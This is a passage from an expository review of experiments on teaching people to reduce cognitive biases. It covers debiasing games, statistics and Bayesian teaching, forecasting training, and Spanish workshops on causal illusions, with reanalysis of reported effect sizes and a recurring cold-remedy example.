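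Korteling and colleagues summarise several similar experiments. Clegg and colleagues found that a game reduced all three biases from the first Pittsburgh experiment for eight weeks, while a video did not reduce confirmation bias. When Shaw and colleagues repeated that study with 234 people, the game again reduced confirmation bias and the attribution error, but not the blind spot. Rhodes and colleagues found four of five games better than a video after eight weeks, but in their second experiment, none of the three games they retested was better after 12 weeks. Lee and colleagues found a game no better than a slideshow lecture, and only people who received both kept their gains for four weeks.

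Such training can therefore probably reduce some biases for two or three months. It is less certain that games work better than cheaper formats. Korteling and colleagues also reject the results on anchoring, because answers to the anchoring questions correlated too weakly with one another to measure a single tendency.

### Learning by comparison

A game teaches through many examples, but players may not notice what the examples have in common. Aczel and colleagues built a lesson around finding those common features. They randomly assigned 154 Hungarian university students to two training groups of 50 and an untrained group of 54. Each training group spent three hours on ten biases, learning some from a lecture with examples and ways to avoid the error, and the rest by analogy. One group learned by analogy the biases that the other learned from the lecture. To learn by analogy, students worked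 out what several outwardly different stories shared, remembered or imagined occasions when they might make the same mistake, and planned what to do about it.

Four weeks later, the students answered one new question on each of nine of the biases. Neither kind of training had a detectable effect on framing (deciding differently when the same facts are worded differently), anchoring, overconfidence, sunk costs, or outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out). The only improvement was in a combined score for four statistical biases, such as neglect of base rates and of sample size. Only the students who had learned these biases by analogy did significantly better on that score than the untrained students, and their lead over the lecture group was not significant.

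Even this one success is uncertain, because Aczel and colleagues tested six outcomes, and a *p*-value of 0.02 on one of them would not be significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. But single questions are crude measures and groups of 50 are small, so the study may have missed modest effects of the lesson.

Aczel and colleagues also asked the trained students whether they had since used the training to make any everyday decisions differently. Fifty-eight percent of those who had learned the statistical biases by analogy said yes, compared with 32 percent of those who had heard the lecture on them. Korteling and colleagues do not accept this as a measure of transfer because it depends entirely on what students remember and choose to report. Students who have just spent three hours on biases can also guess which answer the trainers want.

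### A test without a reminder

In all these experiments, people answered questions that looked like tests of bias. Daniel Kahneman, one of the founders of research on biases, doubted that training would help in ordinary life, where nothing reminds people of the training. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether he was right at HEC Paris, a business school. The school offered graduate students a free session with the missing-neighbour game, and all but two of 318 signed up. The students also solved a business case in one of their regular courses, under a different teacher who didn't mention the game.

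The case put each student in charge of a car racing team. The team could start a race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw and take a guaranteed loss. One graph showed the temperatures at which the engine had failed before, with no clear pattern. A second graph showed the races without a failure. Only a student who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and it has the same structure as the story of the woman with the cold.

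Sellier and colleagues analysed the answers of 290 students who were sure they did not know the case. Of the 182 who had already played the game, 58.8 percent wrongly chose to race, compared with 72.2 percent of the 108 who had not. The trained students made about 13 fewer wrong decisions per hundred students, but most of them still chose wrongly.

The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally gave this result as a 29 percent reduction. The journal's current version gives 19 percent, which is the 13-point difference divided by 72.2. Korteling and colleagues mistake the 19 percent for the share of students who showed transfer.

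The students chose their own training dates, so those who played the game before the case may have differed from those who played it afterward. The early players scored higher on the reflection puzzles, averaging 2.44 out of 3 against 2.18, though the game itself might have caused that. The difference in decisions remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and for grades. It was larger among the 94 students who played within three days of the case, where early and late players should have been more alike. In that group, 48 percent of the trained students and 73 percent of the untrained students chose to race.

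It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Of the students who had played the game at most 11 days earlier, 56.8 percent chose to race, compared with 63.2 percent of those who had played about six or seven weeks earlier. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these two groups. But the second group had only 57 students, and the nine-point difference between it and the untrained students could easily be due to chance.

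The students' written reasons give some idea of what changed. On average, trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing (1.45 versus 2.07), but not significantly more against it. Sellier and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have come up with these arguments after deciding. Korteling and colleagues suspect that the students had merely learned the trick of looking for contrary evidence whenever someone presents a hypothesis. That trick would be useful to anyone judging a cold remedy, if they thought to use it.

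A more serious problem is that withdrawing was both the correct and the cautious choice. To check whether the game had simply made students timid, Sellier and colleagues asked the students how confident they were in their decisions, but a person can be confident and still avoid risks. A second case in which the data favoured racing would have distinguished better judgment from greater caution.

### A semester of practice

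The longest training and the longest follow-up come from philosophy classes at Florida State University. Bishop and colleagues compared 113 students in two critical thinking classes with 284 students in three other introductory philosophy classes, 397 in all. The critical thinking classes taught five rules, among other things:

- **Causal rule:** do not infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- **Regression rule:** expect extreme events to be followed by more ordinary ones.
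- **Sunk cost rule:** do not continue with something because of money or effort that you can't get back.
- **Opportunity cost rule:** compare an option with the best alternative.
- **Gambler's fallacy rule:** do not expect chance to make up for a run of heads with a run of tails.

The first two rules apply directly to the woman with the cold. The regression rule adds another reason for doubt, because if she takes the pills when she feels worst, she will probably feel better soon anyway.

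Training had two steps. In the first, the teacher presented an easy case. In the case for the opportunity cost rule, a person who was allowed to choose one of three envelopes opened the first, found $5 and kept it without looking in the others. Students quickly saw the mistake, put the rule into words themselves and committed to it. They also learned a slogan for each rule, such as "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls".

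The second step took up the rest of the semester. Students worked through harder cases in which the rule was less obvious or their own opinions got in the way, such as whether capital punishment deters crime. The teacher mixed cases for different rules, so students had to work out which applied. When they missed the rule, he reminded them of the easy case they had already agreed on. Besides having the bias explained, students practised recognising the situations where it arises, the second link in the chain.

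At the start and end of the semester, students judged one weak argument for each rule. In the regression question, a baseball player does extra mental exercises after each bad game and nearly always plays better in the next. Students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly this supports the conclusion that the exercises help. Because the arguments are weak, lower ratings are better. The last two columns show the ratings of the 94 students who answered a different set of questions 16 months after the course.

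| Rule | Trained, start → end | Untrained, start → end | Reported *d* | Trained, 16 months later | Untrained, 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4.34 → 2.73 | 4.54 → 4.65 | 0.91 | 3.39 | 4.98 |
| Regression | 4.52 → 2.04 | 4.74 → 4.96 | 1.42 | 3.18 | 4.25 |
| Sunk cost | 5.37 → 1.41 | 5.53 → 5.55 | 2.01 | 1.86 | 4.17 |
| Opportunity cost | 5.38 → 2.24 | 5.38 → 5.65 | 1.35 | 2.32 | 4.95 |
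| Gambler's fallacy | 2.19 → 2.15 | 2.30 → 2.66 | 0.18 | 1.86 | 2.52 |

On four of the five rules, the trained students improved greatly while the others did not improve. The gambler's fallacy question was so easy that students had little room to improve. The reported values of *d* match those produced by the conversion formula that inflated Dyer and Hall's result, but here the formula understates the effects. Dividing the difference between the two groups at the end of the semester by the standard deviation gives values from 1.3 to 2.8. For comparison, Bishop and colleagues cite a psychology course that taught students to tell causal from correlational statements, with a *d* of 0.60.

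Of the 94 students who responded after 16 months, only 28 had taken the critical thinking class. Bishop and colleagues report values of *d* from 0.83 to 1.06 for the four rules, but these measure how differently the two groups' scores changed across all three tests, including the large difference at the end of the semester. On the last test alone, the difference between the groups was about 0.6 standard deviations for regression, 1.0 for the causal rule, 1.3 for sunk costs and 1.5 for opportunity costs. Because so few trained students responded, each of these figures could be off by nearly half a standard deviation in either direction.

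The new questions may also have been easier or harder than the old ones, which makes it hard to tell how much of the training's effect had faded. The untrained students' ratings on sunk costs fell by more than a point. About a quarter of each group responded, and students who had liked the class may have been more willing to.

One of Bishop and colleagues' checks for general doubt repeated the weak argument about a new law and a fall in crime, here of 3 percent, but strengthened it by adding that crime had fallen by only 1 percent in similar countries without the law. At the end of the semester, trained students rated the argument 2.73 without this comparison and 3.97 with it. Untrained students rated the two versions 4.65 and 4.24, so they found the better argument slightly less convincing. The trained students had learned to give an argument credit for including a control group, as well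 as to notice when one was missing.

After 16 months, there was one sign that the trained students had come to doubt sound arguments too. They rated a sound argument about health policy at 5.57, compared with 6.27 among untrained students, and the two groups' ratings of such arguments had changed differently over the three tests (*p* = 0.02). But 5.57 is still a high rating on this scale, and a result from 28 people could easily change.

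Students in the study chose their classes rather than being assigned at random. The two groups had similar scores at the start, so earlier skill cannot explain the gains, but students who choose critical thinking may be keener to learn it. Each test had only one question per rule. The unchanged test format and the teacher's part in the research may also have affected the results, because the trained students knew from their quizzes that he rewarded use of the rules. Bishop and colleagues did not register the study in advance. They did find the same pattern in an earlier study with 395 students, where the gains on four rules lasted at least 19 weeks, but that study had no checks for general doubt.

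Florida State University (2026) announced that the course prompts students to avoid biases "in their everyday personal and professional lives", but the researchers measured only how students rated written arguments.

### Reviews of the wider literature

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that tested whether the effects of bias training last or carry over. They screened 52 articles and found 12 that met their standards. All 12 retested people at least two weeks after training, and the longest interval was 12 weeks. Only one, by Sellier and colleagues, tested far transfer as the review defined it, which required people to behave differently on an unfamiliar problem without knowing it tested bias. The review excluded six other articles that tested only near transfer.

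Eleven of the 12 studies that Korteling and colleagues reviewed used games or videos, and most dealt with the same few biases. They concluded that there is too little evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life. They searched for articles on "debiasing" or "bias mitigation", so they missed much of the research on statistics teaching. They also called for follow-ups of at least a year. Bishop and colleagues have since followed people for that long, but did not measure behaviour outside a test.

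*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) is a larger review, covering 54 randomised trials of training in schools and universities, with 10,941 participants. It combined results on biased answers from the 41 trials where this was possible and found an average effect of 0.26 (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). The measure is Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a small correction for sample size. An effect of this size means the average trained student does better than about 60 percent of untrained students. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of flaws that could distort its result, and successful trials may have been more likely to be published.

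That average is a better guide to what an ordinary lesson achieves than the figures above 1 from Pittsburgh and Florida, because Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores, and Bishop and colleagues drilled a few rules for a whole semester. The reviews and the single experiments also disagree about which biases training can reduce. Swaryandini and colleagues list representativeness among the biases that seem hard to overcome, while Morewedge and colleagues found some of their largest effects for that bias. The University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) reports that training on a range of biases helped most.

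The systematic review *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (2018) identifies the need for better transfer to real life as one of the main challenges in research on medical decisions, too.

None of the four main experiments measured belief in pseudoscience. Morewedge and colleagues mention the false belief that vaccines cause autism as an example of what biased judgment can do, but they did not ask participants about it. Sellier and colleagues measured a decision about a car race, Aczel and colleagues measured answers to bias questions, and Bishop and colleagues measured ratings of arguments. Korteling and colleagues list only biases as outcomes for their 12 studies, and the average that Swaryandini and colleagues report is for biased answers.

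## Teaching Bayesian and statistical reasoning

Courses in probability and statistics teach the standard that biased judgments depart from. A student who knows how far a piece of evidence should change her mind might not need a list of errors to avoid. Bayes's rule is the standard for judging a testimonial about a remedy, but using it well takes more than correct arithmetic.

### Bayes's rule and a testimonial

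Bayes's rule also has a form that gives the probability of a claim directly instead of its odds. First work out how probable it is that the claim is true and the evidence turns up. Then divide by the probability that the evidence turns up at all, whether the claim is true or false. With *H* for the claim, *E* for the evidence and a vertical bar for "given", the rule is:

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) ÷ [*P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) + *P*(*E* | not *H*) × *P*(not *H*)]

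The starting probability, *P*(*H*), is the prior, and the result is the posterior. Take an invented remedy with a 5 percent chance of working. If it works, a user gives it a good testimonial 90 percent of the time. If it doesn't, she still does so 75 percent of the time, because most people with her complaint recover anyway. After one good testimonial, the probability that the remedy works is:

0.90 × 0.05 ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.95) = 0.045 ÷ 0.7575 = 0.059

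The testimonial should therefore raise a reader's confidence from 5 percent to 5.9 percent. The calculation is easier with counts. Of 1,000 such remedies, 50 work, and 45 of those get a good testimonial. The other 950 don't work, but about 713 of them also get one. So about 758 remedies have a good testimonial, and 45 of them, or 5.9 percent, work.

Now give the same testimonial to two people who start from different assumptions.

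| Reader | Prior | Good testimonial if the remedy works | Good testimonial if it does not | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 5% | 90% | 75% | 5.9% |
| Too hopeful about the remedy | 50% | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| Also thinks few people recover without it | 50% | 90% | 20% | 82% |

All three readers calculate correctly, but the third ends up nearly convinced because she is wrong about how many remedies of this kind work and how many patients recover without treatment. Probability courses don't usually teach these medical facts. Their exercises supply numbers that a customer in a pharmacy would have to find herself.

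She also has to ask how the testimonial reached her. If the seller prints only letters from happy customers, the probability of a good testimonial appearing on the packet is close to 100 percent whether or not the remedy works, so reading one should not change her mind.

Strong evidence can correct a bad prior. Suppose a clinical trial would find no benefit 5 percent of the time if the remedy worked and 95 percent of the time if it did not. If the trial finds no benefit, a reader who gave the remedy a 50 percent chance of working should lower that to 5 percent. But knowing Bayes's rule will not necessarily make her look for the trial.

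### Teaching with counts

Psychologists call counts like those in the example natural frequencies. *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, 2001) tested a computer tutorial built around such counts. Some participants learned to turn the percentages in a problem into counts, and others learned to put the percentages into Bayes's rule. Both kinds of training carried over to new problems. Participants who learned to use counts improved more at first and kept their skill better when retested five or more weeks later. The retests used written problems with all the numbers supplied, so they measured near transfer.

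Counts also help people who have had no lesson, but most still get the answer wrong. In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) set out to reconcile twenty years of research on natural frequencies. In the meta-analysis they published the following year, an average of 4 percent of people solved a problem stated in probabilities, and 24 percent solved one stated in natural frequencies.

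The benefit may also go mostly to people who are already good with numbers. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave such problems to 342 college students and found that counts helped mainly those with high scores on a numeracy test. Many readers could therefore still misunderstand a leaflet that gives the evidence on a remedy as counts.

### Statistics lessons and everyday problems

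For most of the twentieth century, psychologists doubted that lessons in abstract rules improve everyday reasoning. Richard Nisbett and his colleagues at the University of Michigan challenged that view in the 1980s. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) began with the law of large numbers, the rule that a larger random sample is likely to represent the population more accurately.

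In their first experiment, 347 adults and high school students in New Jersey took part, and most received up to 25 minutes of training. One group read about the law of large numbers and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn, first one at a time, then in samples of 4 and 25. Another group studied three worked examples on topics such as sport, and a third group did both. Everyone then wrote answers to 18 problems about everyday life, and the law applied to 15 of them. In one, a student must choose between two colleges, and his own impressions conflict with those of his friends. His choice, like the choice of a remedy, depends on how much weight a few personal experiences deserve.

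Untrained participants used some statistical idea in 42 percent of their answers to those 15 problems, compared with 56 percent after the demonstration, 54 percent after the examples and 64 percent after both. Fong and colleagues also rated more of the statistical answers as good in the group with both kinds of training (71 percent) than in the untrained group (54 percent). Another group read only a one-sentence definition of the rule and did no better than untrained people, so a reminder alone can't explain the improvement.

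The worked examples about objective matters such as sport helped just as much with problems about lotteries and personal impressions. The training also did not make people complain about sample size indiscriminately. Seven questions tested whether people would object that a sample was too small when it was not. The lesson made no noticeable difference on four of them, but on the other three, about 16 percent of trained people made this mistake, compared with about 10 percent of untrained people.

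This was still an easy test of transfer. People answered the questions right after the lesson, and the trained groups had read in the instructions that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. Fong and colleagues had deliberately left out problems that almost nobody solves without training.

For a harder test, Fong and colleagues telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course at Michigan. They chose at random which students to call in the first week of the course and which in the last. The caller said she was surveying students' opinions on sports and began with real opinion questions. None of the students voiced any suspicion about the survey's purpose.

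One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually plays worse in his second season. Many students said, for example, that he had stopped trying so hard. A statistical answer is that the winner probably had an unusually good year and his next is likely to be more ordinary. In the first week, 16 percent of students gave a statistical explanation, and in the last week 37 percent did. Fong and colleagues rated 12 percent of the early statistical explanations and 38 percent of the later ones as good. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all students who gave a good statistical answer, which was about 2 percent at the start of the course and about 14 percent at the end.

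A second question was why the best batting average after two weeks of the season is always higher than anyone manages over a full season. The share of statistical answers rose from 50 to 70 percent. The course had no effect on answers to the other two questions. One was about the choice of tie-breaker in squash, and in the other students had to criticise a large study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance. Fong and colleagues could not explain these failures.

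The survey is some of the best evidence that a statistics course can affect thinking outside class. The rookie's decline is an example of the regression rule from the Florida course, which also applies to cold remedies. But the survey included no question about remedies, and most students still missed the statistical explanation for the rookie's decline at the end of the course.

### Two years of graduate school

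A few years of professional training can do more than a single course, depending on the subject. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) tested graduate students at Michigan when they arrived and again two years later. In all, 77 law students, 87 medical students, 24 psychology students and 18 chemistry students completed both tests.

Some questions required statistical reasoning, and others required students to notice a missing comparison. In one of these, a mayor praises his police chief because crime has fallen by 12 percent since the chief took office. Students had to choose the fact that would most weaken the mayor's claim. The right answer was that crime had fallen by 18 percent in the two nearest cities of similar size. Explaining a patient's recovery requires the same kind of comparison.

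Psychology students improved greatly on these questions and medical students improved substantially, while law and chemistry students showed no significant gain. All four groups made only small gains in verbal reasoning, so general growth in ability can't explain the difference. Practice with the test can't explain it either, because other medical students who took it twice within about six weeks did not improve.

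Lehman and colleagues attribute the results to what each subject teaches. Psychology students learn statistics and use it in research on everyday behaviour. Medical students learn that tests can give false positives and that habits such as smoking and drinking coffee tend to go together. Chemistry students rarely encounter such uncertainty in their first two years, and law students get little practice with uncertain causes.

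A smaller study at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave some support to this explanation. It compared first-year with third-year students instead of following the same people. In the social branches of psychology, first-year students answered 40.5 percent of the statistical and methodological questions correctly and third-year students 64.2 percent. In chemistry, the figures were 29.0 and 33.8 percent. Psychology students in branches closer to natural science, such as physiology, did not improve either, though that comparison included only 8 first-year and 9 third-year students.

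The psychologists who wrote the test chose the kind of reasoning that their own subject teaches. Lehman and colleagues defend their scoring by citing agreement among experts, including statisticians, on the correct answers. But the results show only that students improve at reasoning they practise for two years, not that they reject false claims about health. The British doctors who used alternative medicine had presumably also learned that tests can mislead.

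### Does statistics teaching change belief?

Blackmore and Troscianko (1985), in *Belief in the paranormal*, suggested that people may come to believe in psychic powers partly because they misjudge probabilities. A person who underestimates how often coincidences happen will give too much weight to a dream that seems to come true. In their first experiment, believers did worse than disbelievers on most of the probability tasks and were significantly worse at accounting for changes in sample size. If such errors cause belief, teaching the law of large numbers should weaken it.

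*Influence of Research Methods and Statistics Courses on Everyday Reasoning* (Mill, Gray and Mandel, 1994) reports one of the few experiments that measured both reasoning and belief. The participants were psychology students taking introductory courses in statistics and research methods at the same time, randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group took the tests at the start of the semester, as a baseline. The second took them after finishing both courses, and the third after finishing both courses and three additional tutorials on applying the material to more general problems.

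Mill and colleagues found that students who had taken only the courses reasoned no better than the baseline group, either on general problems or when evaluating scientific claims. Students who had also attended the tutorials did significantly better than the baseline group. But the study found no effect of the courses on belief in unsubstantiated phenomena.

The courses alone did not improve students' reasoning. Adding tutorials did, but Mill and colleagues report no accompanying fall in belief. They could easily have missed a small fall, though. The generous estimate based on survey correlations is that better reasoning lowers belief by only about 0.15 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size, an experiment needs about 700 students in each group, which is more than most courses have.

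Later results conflict. *Enhancing and Assessing Critical Thinking in a Psychological Research Methods Course* (Stark, 2012) found that students believed less in the paranormal at the end of the course than at the start. They also got better at evaluating psychological research, but their general critical thinking didn't change, so better general reasoning can't easily explain the drop in belief. Dyer and Hall, by contrast, found no reduction in unwarranted beliefs in the research methods classes they used for comparison. Research methods courses differ, and a teacher who uses astrology or telepathy as an example may change students' minds about those topics directly.

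Students may also pass these courses without learning the central ideas. Nunes, Hatton and Lacroix (2025), in *Do psychology students learn to critically evaluate research evidence?*, tested psychology students on internal validity, meaning how well a study's design supports a conclusion about cause and effect. Scores correlated at only 0.10 with grades in research methods, so grades accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in scores and were a poor guide to whether a student could judge a study's design. Two problems could have weakened the correlation. Students reported their own grades, perhaps inaccurately, and the median was an A−, which left little room for good students to stand out.

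### Forecasting with regular scores

Probability training has had clearer success in forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored tournaments in which university teams competed to predict political and economic events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments conducted during the first two tournaments. The researchers randomly assigned new volunteers to receive probability training or no training. In the first year, a third group was trained to imagine different scenarios. Participants answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italian prime minister before 2012, and they could revise their answers until a question closed.

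The probability training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often an event usually happens. It also taught them to average estimates from different sources and to watch for overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower scores are better. For a yes-or-no question, they squared the gap between the forecast and what happened, did the same for the opposite outcome, and added the two. If a forecaster gave an event a 90 percent chance and it happened, her score was (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it did not happen, her score was 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.5.

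The scoring also rewards honesty about uncertainty. Someone who thinks an event has a 70 percent chance of happening can expect a score of 0.42 if she says so, but a worse 0.60 if she claims to be certain it will happen.

The following table shows average Brier scores at different stages of questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Year and setting | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
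|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| First year, in teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Second year, alone | None | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| | Probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Second year, in teams | None | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| | Probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Among people who worked alone, those with probability training had scores 6 to 10 percent lower at every stage. In the second year, training helped teams only in the middle period. Working in a team often made more difference than training.

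*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) followed the experiment through all four tournaments. The training changed somewhat from year to year but never took more than an hour, and it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent. The gain was modest, but it appeared every year and in forecasts of real events whose outcomes nobody knew in advance.

These volunteers were far from typical. Entry required a university degree and about two hours of tests, and almost two-thirds of them had some postgraduate training. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of 743 of the forecasters, describes them as above average in intelligence and political knowledge. People who enter a forecasting tournament probably also care more than most about whether their beliefs are accurate, and caring about accuracy may be one of the conditions for reasoning skill to affect belief.

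The forecasters also received frequent feedback. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and participants had to answer at least 25 a year to be paid. They could see their own scores and those of the best forecasters in their group. Untrained participants saw their scores too, so feedback alone can't explain the advantage of training. Feedback may have helped people remember and apply what they had learned, but the experiment had no group that was trained but not shown scores, so it couldn't test this.

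Spiritual and health claims rarely bring such feedback. When a healer says she has balanced someone's energy, nobody sets a date for checking, and people don't agree on what would prove her wrong. With a cold remedy, the result is visible but misleading. Suppose 90 percent of colds clear up within ten days without treatment, and a woman who takes useless pills gives herself a 90 percent chance of recovering in that time. Her average Brier score will be 0.18, which is excellent, but she can go on believing that the pills cure her because her forecasts don't test what causes her recoveries.

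To test that belief, she would have to predict something that depends on whether the pills work, such as whether the next large trial will find them better than a placebo. One such question may take years to resolve, whereas 114 questions closed in the second year of the tournament alone. Mellers and colleagues also scored only predictions about world events, so their results do not show whether better forecasters also become more sceptical about remedies.

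## Workshops that let people experience a false cure

To test her pills, the woman with the cold would have to compare colds with and without them. Psychologists at several Spanish universities have developed workshops that teach people to make this comparison or, more generally, to look for evidence against their first idea. In most of the workshops, the instructors first convince participants that a worthless product works, or that a fake test has described their personality, and then explain how they did it.

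These workshops reduce causal illusions on a laboratory task, and one large study still found a reduction six months later. Only one of the experiments also measured belief, and it found a change only on a topic mentioned in the lesson.

### Forty patients and a useless drug

The task is a simple computer game in which the player acts as a doctor who has to find out whether a new drug cures an invented disease. For each of forty patients in turn, the player decides whether to give the drug and then sees whether the patient recovers. At the end, the player rates the drug from 0 (useless) to 100 (completely effective). To produce a causal illusion, the researchers program the game so that 75 percent of patients recover with or without the drug.

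Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, describe the usual standard for a correct answer, which is called contingency. It is the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it:

contingency = (treated patients who recover ÷ all treated patients) − (untreated patients who recover ÷ all untreated patients)

Suppose the player treats 28 patients and 21 recover. Of the 12 untreated patients, 9 recover. The contingency is 21/28 − 9/12 = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so the drug makes no difference and should be rated 0. Untrained players often rate such a drug at 50 or more.

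One reason is that most players give the drug to more than half of their patients. The following table shows what players see when they treat different numbers of patients. The last column shows how much one extra recovery would change the rate among untreated patients.

| Patients treated | Treated patients who recover | Untreated patients who recover | Contingency | Untreated recovery rate with one more recovery |
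|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 0 | 80% |
| 28 | 21 of 28 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 83% |
| 36 | 27 of 36 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 40 | 30 of 40 | No untreated patients | Unknown | – |

A player who gives the drug to 36 patients sees 27 recover, but the four untreated patients are too few to give a reliable recovery rate without the drug. A player who treats everyone sees 30 apparent cures and, like the woman who takes her pills for every cold, has no untreated cases to compare them with.

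Matute and colleagues report that the illusion is strongest when recovery and treatment are both frequent. People can't change how often colds clear up by themselves, but they can change how often they take a remedy, so a lesson might help by persuading them to leave some cases untreated.

### From a summer camp to forty schools

Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, tried the first of these workshops on 62 pupils, mostly aged about 14 or 15, at a technology and robotics summer camp. The instructors showed them a small bar of ordinary ferrite and said it was a new material that improved mental and physical performance by stimulating the nervous system. They attached a bar to each pupil's wrist and handed out mazes and letter puzzles. The instructors told the pupils that earlier users had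 felt especially quick, but the pupils never did these tasks without the bar, so they could not tell whether it helped.

Participants then did strength, balance and flexibility exercises, first without the bar and then with it. People tend to do better on a second attempt because they have practised and warmed up, so the bar seemed to work. Sellers of "performance" bracelets had used similar demonstrations in their advertising.

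The instructors then taught the pupils about comparison. They asked whether a herb must work if 80 percent of the people who take it feel better. The pupils learned that they could not answer without knowing how many people feel better without the herb. They also learned that a comparison can be unfair. For example, a fertiliser tested on a rainy farm will look good beside an unfertilised farm in a dry region, even if the fertiliser has no effect. The pupils then discussed what had been wrong with the tests of the bar, and the instructors admitted that the bar was a fake.

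The whole session took about 80 minutes. A random half of the pupils played the doctor game before the workshop and the other half played it afterwards. Those who had the workshop first rated the useless drug at 30.6 on average, compared with 61.7 for the others, a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. They also gave it to 56 percent of their patients, compared with 75 percent in the other group.

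All the pupils also judged a second, effective drug, which raised the recovery rate from 12.5 to 75 percent. Both groups rated it at just over 70. The workshop therefore improved discernment on this task, making pupils more sceptical of the useless drug but not of the effective one.

But these pupils had chosen a technology camp, and they took the test minutes after a lesson about a herbal remedy. Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, repeated the workshop in ordinary Spanish schools, using a metal ring instead of the ferrite bar. After a pilot with 287 pupils, they ran the main study with 1,668 pupils, aged about 14 on average, in 40 schools. Pandemic rules prevented them from mixing classes, so they randomly assigned whole classes instead of individual pupils. The comparison classes attended an equally long workshop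 on astronomy and space travel.

Before the instructors revealed the trick, 90 percent of the pupils said that the ring worked at least a little, and 63 percent said that it worked quite well or very well. The lesson then used an example almost identical to the case of the woman with the cold to explain why a comparison is needed.

In the game that followed, trained pupils gave the useless drug to 53 percent of patients and untrained pupils to 66 percent. The trained pupils also rated it lower, with a reported effect size of 0.48. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of a drug that worked.

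Martínez and colleagues label the 0.48 as Cohen's *d*, but it matches a different measure, the rank-biserial correlation. This is the chance that a randomly chosen trained pupil gave a lower rating than a randomly chosen untrained pupil, minus the chance of the reverse. It follows from their test statistic of 177,751.5 and the sizes of the two groups:

1 − 2 × 177,751.5 ÷ (837 × 823) = 0.48

With ties counted as half, the trained pupil gave the lower rating in about 74 percent of such pairs. If the ratings followed bell curves, this would correspond to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.9, so the immediate effect was probably almost twice as large as labelled. The same calculation gives 0.02 for the working drug, compared with the published 0.20. This is reassuring, because a true difference of 0.20 would have suggested that the pupils had also become slightly more doubtful about an effective drug.

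Six months later, 353 pupils from ten of the schools took an online test with a new story, in which they were scientists of the future testing whether an injection made dangerous aliens harmless. Of these pupils, 257 had received the workshop, including those from the former comparison classes, who had received it after their first test. The other 96 came from non-participating classes in the same schools.

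Trained pupils again rated the useless injection lower than untrained pupils did. The reported *d* of 0.27 is also a rank-biserial correlation, equivalent to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.5, so roughly half of the immediate effect remained. The two groups still gave similar ratings to an injection that worked.

This follow-up is weaker evidence than the first test. Martínez and colleagues had picked schools with at least three classes in the same year and invited only two of them, but they do not describe choosing the untrained class at random. All the trained pupils had played the doctor game before and been told the study's purpose, so some of their advantage may come from recognising the game behind the new story. The analysis also treated pupils as independent although classmates had attended the same session, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The immediate difference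 is so large that this hardly matters, but the six-month difference is less certain.

The alien story was an unusually good test of transfer because it changed the subject and came half a year after the lesson. But the format stayed the same, with a series of cases, a choice to treat or not, and a final rating. The pupils also knew they were supposed to test the injection, whereas customers in a pharmacy aren't asked to test what they buy.

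Neither the camp study nor the school study included a questionnaire about belief in real remedies or the paranormal. The only real object the pupils rated was the ring, and they rated it before the lesson. The studies show that pupils judged invented treatments more accurately, which is the first link between training and behaviour. They do not show that pupils gave up any belief they already held.

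### The experiment that also measured belief

In their 2018 experiment, Barberia and colleagues measured both causal illusions and belief. They randomly assigned 106 psychology undergraduates to one of two rooms during a regular class. The 47 students in one room had the lesson before taking the tests, and the 59 in the other had it afterwards.

This lesson used the fake personality report and the number puzzle. The report was supposedly based on two short computer tasks, naming colours and matching shapes. On average, students in both rooms rated its accuracy at about 80 out of 100. Psychologists call this readiness to accept a vague description as one's own the Barnum effect.

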